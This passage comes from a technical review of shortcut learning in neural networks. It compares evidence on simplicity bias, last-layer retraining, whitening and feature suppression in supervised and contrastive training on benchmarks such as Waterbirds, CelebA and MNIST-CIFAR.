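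Each of these artificial inputs is a list of 50 numbers. In a *linear* coordinate, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. In a *5-slab* coordinate, the classes alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs several thresholds to tell them apart. Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. This definition addresses the complaint about uncontrolled difficulty, at least for artificial data.

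One dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and any one of the 50 determined the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear coordinate. Scrambling every slab coordinate left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling the linear coordinate reduced it to about 0.5. A wider network also used only the linear coordinate when there were 249 slab coordinates. Without the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

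In a harsher test, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate noisy, so that it could classify at most 95% of the examples correctly, and paired it with 7-slab coordinates that still predicted the label perfectly. The training set had 40,000 examples. Fully connected networks reached only 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on new data, and scrambling the linear coordinate reduced them to chance. The same networks reached 100% when trained on the slabs alone. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

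Training accuracy in this test was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear coordinate alone makes possible. The networks must also have fitted most of the examples that the coordinate misclassifies, but this fit failed on new data, so they presumably memorised those examples. Memorisation can therefore hide the accuracy lost by relying on a noisy shortcut, even with 40,000 examples.

Several common remedies failed on these datasets:

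- Dropout and weight regularisation left the preference for the simplest feature intact, as did other optimisers and activation functions.
- Ensembles, which average the predictions of independently trained networks, still relied only on the simplest feature, because each member had learned the same one.
- Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, made fully connected networks somewhat more robust by combining several simple features. They still ignored all the complex ones.

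Shah and colleagues also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer. The data has one linear coordinate and one 3-slab coordinate, each of which perfectly predicts the label, and many coordinates of noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies almost perfectly. Its weights on the linear coordinate are far larger than those on the slab coordinate, which have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, another standard classification loss, so this kind of neglect can occur without cross-entropy. It covers only a fixed number of steps, so it does not show what happens in longer training.

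All of these tests measure whether the networks use the vehicles in their answers, so the hidden layers may still encode them. Only probes can settle whether they do, ideally on networks trained with several strengths of correlation between the two halves. Hermann and Lampinen used probes to show that supervised networks can lose a feature from their representations as well as stop using it in their answers, but they worked with different images and much smaller training sets.

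### More data and harder features

Critics have also questioned the artificial data. According to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), researchers used semi-synthetic images such as MNIST-CIFAR because they lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues provided a definition for networks with one hidden layer and showed that these networks have the same bias.

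Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, kept the data artificial but varied its amount. Every feature in these experiments is a noisy *k-parity*. It has $d$ bits, and its value depends on whether a secret half of them contains an odd number of ones. Longer features are harder to learn because there are more possible halves, 6 for a 4-bit feature and 924 for a 12-bit one. To lower a feature's predictivity, Paren makes it disagree with the label in a fixed share of examples. This separates two properties that many experiments confound, *predictivity* (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and *availability* (how easily a given network can extract it).

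Paren trained multilayer perceptrons and small transformers. In one test, similar to Hermann and Lampinen's, the first feature always had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the second had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network always used the more predictive feature, even when it was the harder one. The transformers needed more training steps as the data grew. When the number of steps was fixed, they learned neither feature once the dataset was large enough.

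This result limits what we can conclude from 256 examples. With 80,000 examples, a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 is wrong 12,000 times, and memorising 12,000 exceptions is much harder than memorising 51. But the result doesn't overturn the earlier experiments. Both of Paren's features are parities that no linear layer can compute, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's easy feature and Shah and colleagues' simplest one are linear, so the gap in difficulty between Paren's features was smaller. Paren also trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, while Shah and colleagues' networks failed on the noisy linear data under ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

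A second test combined one perfect feature with five weak ones, each with a predictivity of 0.6. A majority vote of the weak features would be right about 68% of the time. When the weak features had 4 or 6 bits each, both kinds of network, trained on 8,000 examples, struggled to use a perfect feature of 10 bits or more. Without the weak features, both could learn a perfect feature of 16 bits from the same number of examples.

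That looks like suppression, but if competition from easy features were the whole explanation, the easiest competitors should have done the most damage. Instead, the networks coped with a perfect feature of up to 12 bits when the weak features had only 2 bits each, which made them the easiest to learn. The 4-bit and 6-bit features also add more irrelevant bits to the input, which give a network more ways to memorise the training set, so part of the failure may come from those extra bits. Paren attributes the failure to a lack of data.

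When every batch contained fresh examples, the perceptrons improved in every case, but the transformers often got worse and failed to learn the harder perfect features. This happened even without a competing feature. On a single noiseless 12-bit parity, the transformers stayed at 50% accuracy after 10,000 training steps with fresh examples, but reached 100% with 8,000 repeated examples. So a transformer may miss a hard feature because it had too little training time, regardless of the other features in the data.

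Paren's last dataset combined five features of increasing size and predictivity, from a 4-bit feature with 60% predictivity to a 12-bit feature with 100%. A tenth of the examples could be classified correctly only with the hardest feature, another tenth only with one of the two hardest, and so on. No network came close to perfect accuracy on new data. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer did best, at almost 78%. With more data, the perceptrons overtook the transformers. Like Shah and colleagues' tests, Paren's measure whether a network uses a feature, not whether the feature can be decoded from the network's representations.

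### Brightness and fine texture in real images

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, looked for the same problem in real image datasets with no planted shortcut. They chose tasks that depend more on fine texture than on an object's outline: classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, and telling AI-generated images from photographs. The datasets range from about 30,000 to 350,000 images. They used CIFAR-10 as a comparison because its objects have recognisable shapes.

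Any image can be split into patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading across the whole picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies one band at a time from both the training and the test images, and trained a new network from scratch after each removal. Removing part of an image can't add information about its class, so if accuracy rises, the remaining frequencies must contain useful information that an earlier network had failed to use.

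Accuracy did rise on all the texture tasks, by up to ten percentage points. The effect was large on GTOS, a set of ground surfaces in 40 classes. These are ResNet-50's accuracies, averaged over six training configurations for each optimiser:

| Low-frequency bands removed | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 75.3% |

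Şirin and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete images by removing one frequency band at a time from the test images. These networks depended heavily on the lowest band, which contributed 28 points of accuracy on GTOS and 24 on the tissue samples. Networks trained without the lowest bands used a wider range of higher frequencies. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6 points.

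Reliance on low frequencies hurt accuracy more when conditions changed. Fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70 points. Removing low frequencies recovered up to 40 of those points.

Şirin and colleagues attribute their results to simplicity bias and gradient starvation, in which one feature loses training signal because another already classifies the examples correctly. Part of the gain on GTOS may have a more modest explanation. Almost all of that gain comes from removing the first band, which is the average brightness and colour of the image. Average brightness depends on the light as well as the ground, so removing it makes images of the same surface more alike. A network might learn better from such images even if no feature had been suppressing another.

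The pattern isn't universal either. Şirin and colleagues tested four architectures on three texture datasets, and removing low frequencies improved accuracy in ten of the twelve cases. The other two were vision transformers trained on fabrics, which kept relying on low frequencies even after the researchers had removed several bands. The fabric photographs show people wearing the clothes, so the background and the outline of the body remain available as cues.

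Large pretrained networks also varied in how they responded to the removal of low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues froze three of them and trained only a linear classifier on top for GTOS. DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels, still gained about 1.5 points of accuracy. DINOv3, roughly ten times larger, neither gained nor lost accuracy when they removed the first few bands. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply because its representation depended on the low frequencies and the classifier could not compensate using finer detail.

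## The case that supervised networks learn the features but do not use them

A network that ignores the vehicle below a digit may still represent vehicles well. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is often the case, and that the network ignores the feature because of the weights in its last layer. They accept that artificial data like Hermann and Lampinen's can make a network suppress a predictive feature, but think this often doesn't happen in practical problems.

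### Birds on the wrong background

Their main example is Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, the background usually matches the bird:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

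Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on several versions of Waterbirds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
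| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network never saw a bird on the wrong background in training, and it fails on most images in its worst group. When the background is removed, it recognises birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. The result also holds when the task is to name the background and the bird is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was then 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds alone.

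The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned to use the background as a shortcut, yet it scores just 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds therefore lower accuracy on their own, and the 73.8% in the second row doesn't measure only reliance on the shortcut. The 38.4% is too low for unfamiliar backgrounds alone to explain.

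The test on grey backgrounds uses the network's own last layer, so it shows that the network does use the bird. The background simply outweighs it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores nearly add up:

$$\text{score(image)} \approx \text{score(bird alone)} + \text{score}$$

Suppose a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network outputs "landbird" even though it correctly detected the duck.

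### Replacing one layer

If the network only weights its features badly, a new last layer should fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting, and it is a form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take images that the network did not train on. Keep all those in the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each other group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
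4. Record the network's representation of each image, and rescale every number in it to have mean zero and variance one.
5. Fit a new linear layer by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random draws and average the weights.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to training a linear probe for the label, so the repaired network's accuracy also measures how well the probe can decode the core feature.

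Kirichenko and colleagues compared the method with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst-served group. Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example, while last-layer retraining needs this only for the smaller held-out set. Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and two collections of text. These are the worst-group accuracies:

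| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The improvement comes with lower accuracy when the shortcut still works. If the groups are as common as they were in training, average accuracy falls from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

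Group DRO might do well because it learns better features or because it weights the same features better. To distinguish between these explanations, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, gave new last layers to networks trained with ordinary training and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was originally 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new last layers, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO no longer had an advantage.

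Izmailov and colleagues found much the same on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. Once every network had a new last layer, ordinary training was at most one or two points behind any method designed to help the worst group. A new last layer did not improve the best networks trained with group DRO, which suggests that their features already had nearly the right weights.

### What pretraining contributed

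All the image networks in these comparisons had learned from ImageNet first, and ImageNet includes many birds. The Waterbirds results may therefore show only that a few thousand biased images don't erase what a network already knows. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out either the pretraining or the training on the biased dataset:

| How the network learned its features | Waterbirds, own last layer | Waterbirds, new last layer | CelebA, own last layer | CelebA, new last layer |
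|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The biased dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | n/a | 88.7% | n/a | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the worst-group accuracy achieved by retraining the last layer comes from ImageNet pretraining. A network that was never trained on Waterbirds reaches 88.7% with a new last layer, and training the whole network on Waterbirds adds only about four points. Without ImageNet pretraining, a network with a retrained last layer gets 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Izmailov and colleagues obtained 94.0% from a larger network pretrained only on a bigger version of ImageNet, and 94.3% after also training it on Waterbirds. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

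CelebA better supports the idea that ordinary training learns the core feature. A network trained from random weights still reaches 85.0% with a new last layer, well above the 73.1% from ImageNet features alone. But gender is a weak shortcut in this dataset. About 14% of the training photographs show blond women and 44% show other women, so even among women the best guess is "not blond". A network that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone and be right 85% of the time. The ordinary network's average accuracy is over 95%, which it can't reach without using hair colour. Cross-entropy therefore strongly favours learning the core feature, unlike in the experiments where colour and shape each determine the label.

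A third experiment comes closer to that situation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights on coloured handwritten digits, with five classes of two digits each. These are its worst-group accuracies:

| How often the colour matches the class | Own last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

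A network trained without any correlation between colour and class reaches 94.5%, compared with 77.3% when colour always gives the answer. Much of the information about the digit's shape therefore remains decodable despite the shortcut, though clearly less than without it. The experiment has no untrained baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the 77.3% comes from training. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran probes on pairs of joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, and the harder half usually remained decodable.

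A probe trained on balanced data shows that a linear layer can use the feature when given the right examples, but not that the biased training taught the network the feature or that the network would use it without those examples. The probe also learns from the balanced data, but that data alone can't explain the results. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the entire ResNet-50 from scratch on the same balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. The useful features must therefore have come from the earlier training, whether on ImageNet or on the biased dataset.

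### How much a new last layer can repair

Even with pretraining, some of the damage from shortcuts is below the last layer. To measure how much, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained one network on clean data, where the shortcut does not predict the label, and another on skewed data. In the harsher of their two settings, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with versions in which the shortcut matched the label. The damage is the excess error on clean test images, where the skewed network makes more errors than the clean one.

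Tsoy and Konstantinov then trained the lower layers on skewed data and the last layer on clean data, both at the same time. Any excess error that remains must come from the features. They repeated this with more and more of the upper layers learning from clean data, which shows where the rest of the damage arises. These are the results for Waterbirds, with networks that had first learned from ImageNet:

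| Network | Error, clean training | Error, skewed training | Excess removed by a clean last layer | Excess from the block just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 19.9% | 69% | 23% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67% | 29% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 67% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 80% | 17% |

For ResNet-18, skewed training adds about 16 percentage points of error, and a last layer trained on clean data removes about 11 of them. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe all of the added error as forgetting the core feature, and conclude that most of the forgetting happens in the deeper layers. But the part that a new last layer can repair is what Kirichenko and colleagues mean by bad weighting. On this reading, bad weighting accounts for two-thirds to four-fifths of the added error on Waterbirds, and the features account for the rest. A clean last layer removed 67% to 88% of the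 added error on CelebA and 76% to 81% on CIFAR-10 photographs watermarked with a digit.

Without ImageNet pretraining, skewed training adds more error, but a clean last layer removes a similar share of it. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights has an error of 7.1% after clean training and 36.7% after skewed training. A clean last layer removes 66% of the difference, which leaves about ten percentage points. The network reached 7.1% with about as many birds as Waterbirds has, placed on random backgrounds, which suggests that the dataset's small size isn't the only reason Kirichenko and colleagues' network did so badly without pretraining. However, the two experiments used different training settings, and Tsoy and Konstantinov report average error.

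They also compare each network with one trained on clean data rather than with an untrained one. So their results show that the shortcut leaves the core feature less usable than clean training would, but they don't show that training made the feature less decodable than it was at the start.

If later layers lose the core feature, earlier layers may still contain it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained a new classifier on features selected from every layer. This gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks than using the last layer alone. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that retraining more layers could lower accuracy, which on Waterbirds fell from 93.1% with a new last layer to 90.7% with a new final block. But a new block has to learn its features from the small balanced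 set, while Hameed and colleagues used features the network already had.

Last-layer retraining also only partly reduces the preference for texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures whose texture had been replaced, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gives 81.4%.

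### Why the last layer prefers the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov also ran the opposite experiment, with skewed data for the last layer and clean data for everything below it. On Waterbirds, less than 1% of the excess error remained. Although the last layer was trained on images whose background nearly always matched the bird, it hardly relied on the background unless the layers below had also learned from skewed data. On CelebA, up to 17.5% of the excess remained. So most of the excess error originates in the lower layers, even though retraining the last layer can remove most of it. The lower layers make the shortcut prominent, and the last layer then gives it too much weight.

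Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, offer an explanation of how prominence affects the weights. Many linear classifiers, including logistic regression with the usual penalty, prefer solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the representation along its $k$-th main direction of variation, and let $v_k$ be how strongly that direction affects the classifier's score. The sum of squared weights is then

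$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the background varies along a direction with variance 25 and the bird along one with variance 1, giving the bird the same effect on the score incurs 25 times the penalty on squared weights. The classifier therefore relies more on the background, even if the bird predicts the label better. This gives practical importance to Lampinen and colleagues' finding that an easy feature can account for far more of the variation in a hidden layer than a hard one that the network has learned equally well.

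Whitening removes this preference by rotating and rescaling the representation so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Holstege and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, froze its features and fitted new linear classifiers on data in which the background still predicted the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher with whitened features than with the original ones, and 23.6 points higher than with standardised features. Standardisation rescales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening does not use group labels.

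This is good evidence for Kirichenko and colleagues' position, because the features were the same in each comparison and only how the classifier used them differed. It also makes probe results harder to interpret. A probe trained on correlated data can score badly because it is biased toward high-variance directions, as the network's last layer is. Balanced data reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it, since whitening also improved Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds.

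Whitening helps only if the shortcut lies along the high-variance directions. It also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not be a simple feature and that a classifier may need them to judge how two sentences relate.

### Coloured patches on skin images

A network may still use the shortcut even after its worst-group accuracy improves. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on images of benign and malignant skin lesions. In 46% of the benign training images, a coloured patch is stuck to the patient's skin. No malignant training image has one, so in the training set a patch always indicates a benign lesion. Le and colleagues pasted patches into malignant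 images to create the missing combination for retraining and testing.

| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new last layer detects many more of the cancers without a patch, but it also produces far more false positives. Accuracy on these cancers rose by 21 percentage points, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 because benign lesions without a patch are now the worst group.

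The table also casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from ignoring patches. Both malignant groups improved and both benign groups got worse, as would be expected if the network had simply become more likely to answer "malignant". The change in class balance may have caused this shift, since the original training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one and the retraining set had equal numbers. Also, pasting in a patch had not made the original network miss more cancers. After retraining, the network does best on the two groups with patches. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since every patch on a malignant image was pasted.

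Le and colleagues also mapped which part of the image each unit in the second-to-last layer responded to. Some units responded mainly to the patch and others mainly to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero but kept some of these mixed units.

In a follow-up, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, gave each unit a score for how much of the region it responded to lay on the shortcut. They compared the average score of the units in use before and after last-layer retraining:

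| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Average shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% → 71% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| Vision transformer, skin lesions | 16% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

Accuracy rose sharply, but the units the network used were about as focused on the shortcut as before. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining finds a better combination of units instead of picking out those that represent the core feature. They see no guarantee that retraining eliminates the network's reliance on the shortcut.

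The scores alone can't show whether the repaired network still relies on the shortcut, because a linear layer may need a shortcut unit to cancel the shortcut. If one unit responds to the lesion plus the patch, and another to the patch alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the lesion. A classifier that ignores patches would then have to keep both units. A more direct test would add or remove a patch in an image and check whether the network's answer changes.

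## Whether the comparisons gave the shortcut the same role

A supervised network could lower its loss by using the coloured patches on the skin images, because they predicted the diagnosis, whereas the digits that Chen and colleagues pasted on ImageNet photographs did not predict the class. For their comparison to show that suppression is a problem of contrastive training, the supervised network must have been trained on the same images as SimCLR, been able to lower its loss as much by using the digits, and ended up representing both digits and objects. The images were the same, but the other two conditions are doubtful.

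### What the digits were worth to each network

By the formula for RandBit, a network that reads only the digits can lower SimCLR's contrastive loss by up to 6.2 nats, from 6.93 to about 0.70, when there are 1,000 distinct digits. The digits don't help the supervised network, because knowing the digit doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the class, which starts at $\log 1000$, or 6.91 nats.

Chen and colleagues also measured only how well the supervised network classified the objects. They did not probe it for digits, so it may have lost the digits as thoroughly as SimCLR lost the objects. Hermann and Lampinen found that supervised training did make irrelevant features less decodable.

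Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, tested supervised networks on both features of similar images. Each image shows a handwritten digit on a randomly chosen photograph. There are ten classes of digit and ten of background object, so chance accuracy is 10% for both.

| Training | Digit accuracy | Background accuracy |
|---|---|---|
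| Supervised, digit labels | 96.1% | 11.4% |
| Supervised, background labels | 12.9% | 56.7% |
| Supervised, both labels | 93.0% | 54.5% |
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |

The network trained on background labels was no better at recognizing digits than SimCLR. Similarly, in photographs of faces, a network trained on ethnicity labels identified age 42.1% of the time and gender 76.8%, compared with 43.9% and 78.1% for SimCLR. Supervised training seems to prevent suppression only of the features that are labelled. However, the main text doesn't describe how Li and colleagues tested a supervised network on an attribute missing from its labels, so the testing method might partly explain the low figures.

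This matters for MultiDigits, the canvases with one large and one small digit. Chen and colleagues never state what labels the supervised network received. The labels more likely named both digits, since the network did equally well on both. In that case, its 99% accuracy on the small digit is unsurprising because that digit was half of the answer. If the labels named only the large digit, that accuracy would be impressive, although a network that learns to recognize digits at many scales might recognize small ones anyway. Either way, nothing suggests that the large digit predicted the small one, so MultiDigits doesn't test a shortcut to the label.

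### Fog that does not predict the class

The fog and frost comparison in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* has the same limitation. Each CIFAR-10 image kept the same corruption every time the network saw it. Both views of a foggy image therefore shared the fog, and SimCLR could use it to match them. But the corruption was unrelated to the class, so it could not help the supervised network identify the object.

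The paper's theory explains why this difference matters. It analyses a linear model that, like SimCLR, brings two views of an image together while keeping different images apart. With unlimited data, the model ranks each direction of variation in the input by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{variance between images}}{\text{variance between images} + \text{variance added by augmentation}}$$

and keeps the directions with the highest ratios. Suppose the object feature has a variance of 1 between images, fog has a variance of 4, and the augmentations add 1 to each. The ratio is 0.5 for the object and 0.8 for the fog, so the model prefers the fog. More images don't help, because the ratios stay the same. The remedy is to add random fog to the augmentations. In this example, the object wins once the added fog has a variance above 3, which brings the fog's ratio below 0.5.

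A linear supervised model doesn't need this remedy. With enough images, any chance association between fog and class averages out, and the model ignores the fog regardless of the augmentations. But the proof assumes that the fog is independent of the label. If most ships were photographed in fog, adding more images would not remove the association between fog and ships.

The markers on Gao and colleagues' chest X-rays likewise helped only the contrastive model.

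### Four combinations of shortcut and training

Trifeature allows a fairer comparison because researchers can make colour either independent of shape or perfectly predictive of it, and can train a network with either shape labels or pairs of views.

| | Supervised training on shape | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour independent of shape | Shape becomes more decodable than with random weights, and irrelevant features become less decodable (Hermann and Lampinen) | Encoders with a lower loss tend to represent colour better and shape worse (Robinson and colleagues) |
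| Each shape has its own colour | Colour ends up much more decodable than shape, and shape falls below its untrained level in some layers (Hermann and Lampinen) | No result from either group |

Chen and colleagues' comparison belongs in the top row, where the easy feature helps only the contrastive network. Most of the evidence against supervised training comes from the bottom left cell. The top right and bottom left cells differ in both the training method and the role of the shortcut, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of either.

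The empty cell is hard to predict because giving each shape its own colour also changes the contrastive task. In the earlier batch of 512 images, about 102 of a view's negatives share its colour. If shape varies independently, using both shape and colour lowers the best achievable loss from roughly 4.6 to 2.4 nats. If each shape has its own colour, all 102 negatives also share the view's shape, so shape rules out none of them. This suggests that learning shape lowers SimCLR's loss less when colour predicts shape.

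### Both kinds of training on the same images

*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) reports a close equivalent of the missing experiment. Shi, Torr and colleagues used CdSprites images, which show ovals, hearts and squares, each shape in its own colour. They trained one network with labels to identify the shapes, and others without labels using SimCLR and two methods that have no negatives, BYOL and SimSiam. They also used a version of Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR images, with cars and planes as the harder feature.

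After training, Shi and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted two linear classifiers to it, one on images where the shortcut predicted the label and one on images where it did not. The table shows how well each classifier identified the harder feature when the shortcut no longer helped. The figures for the first classifier are calculated from the difference they report between the two.

| Harder feature | Encoder | Classifier fitted with the shortcut | Classifier fitted without it |
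|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (chance 33.3%) | Supervised | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| | SimCLR | 33.3% | 87.8% |
| | BYOL | 33.2% | 91.1% |
| Vehicle (chance 50%) | Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| | SimCLR | 50.3% | 85.8% |
| | BYOL | 51.6% | 84.8% |

A classifier fitted with the shortcut does not use the harder feature, whichever encoder it has, so judging by the final answers alone, all the networks seem to have failed equally. The second classifier shows that the contrastive encoders represent the harder feature well, while the supervised encoders barely represent it, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found.

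Shi and colleagues give no accuracy for untrained networks, so their table alone can't show that supervised training made the vehicles less decodable. But in Shah and colleagues' experiments, where the vehicles were cars and trucks, a linear classifier applied directly to the photographs reached 68.9%. Accuracy with Shi and colleagues' supervised encoder was only 51.5%, so the encoder had probably discarded information that was easy to read from the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, could usually decode the harder half of similar joined images. Network size may partly explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues used only four convolutional layers in this experiment.

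They also tuned each method separately, so the encoders differed in more than their training objective. On the joined images, the supervised network was half as wide as SimCLR's and was trained with a much lower learning rate. On CdSprites, it was twice as wide as SimCLR's and its representation was eight times as long, so a lack of capacity can't explain its poor result there.

The supervised network no longer failed when the correlation was imperfect. At correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, classifiers fitted without the shortcut recovered shape perfectly from both supervised and contrastive encoders. This fits the information bound, because ignoring shape raises the supervised loss when the correlation is imperfect.

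SimCLR learned shape even though colour predicted it perfectly, which is harder to explain. Shi and colleagues argue that unsupervised methods have to represent the input itself, not just whatever predicts a label. The number of colours probably matters too. With three colours and batches of 64 images, about 42 of a view's 126 negatives share its colour. Colour alone therefore lowers the loss only from 4.8 to 3.8 nats, and the network has to use other differences, such as size and orientation, to lower it further. An encoder that captures an outline well enough to compare sizes and angles may also end up representing its shape. Likewise, the joined images have only two kinds of digit, which aren't enough to distinguish many images, so SimCLR benefits from representing the details of each vehicle.

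The shortcut was therefore strong for the supervised network and weak for the contrastive one. In contrast, the digits pasted on ImageNet photographs were useless to the supervised network and strong for SimCLR. Shi and colleagues suggest that Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they did not account for the linear classifier's bias. A better explanation may be that the shortcut played a different role in the two comparisons.

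The difference between the two kinds of training is smaller on more realistic images. Shi and colleagues used tissue scans from several hospitals and satellite images from several regions. They selected training images so that the hospital or region predicted the label perfectly, then fitted the final classifiers on images from new hospitals or regions. All the networks had the same architecture.

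| Images and measure | Training set | Supervised | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, average accuracy | Original | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| | Hospital predicts the label | 73.4% | 85.8% |
| Satellite, worst-group accuracy | Original | 35.6% | 29.9% |
| | Region predicts the label | 25.7% | 26.3% |

Supervised training lost more accuracy in both cases, but on the satellite images it fell only to about SimCLR's level. On the tissue scans, BYOL reached 74.8%, hardly better than supervised training, whose result varied by about six points between runs. Selecting the images also made the training sets smaller, which may explain some of the losses.

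Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, found a similar advantage in medical imaging. Models that had learned from images and text relied less on shortcuts than fully supervised models, and lost them faster during further training on labelled data. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that image–text training shifted models towards markers and devices. But Palepu and Beam studied shortcuts associated with the outcome to be predicted, while Gao and colleagues' explanation concerns features that match an image to its own report.

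### Labels inside a contrastive loss

Supervised contrastive training helps to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the contrastive loss. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. It resembles SimCLR, except that every image of the same class counts as a positive:

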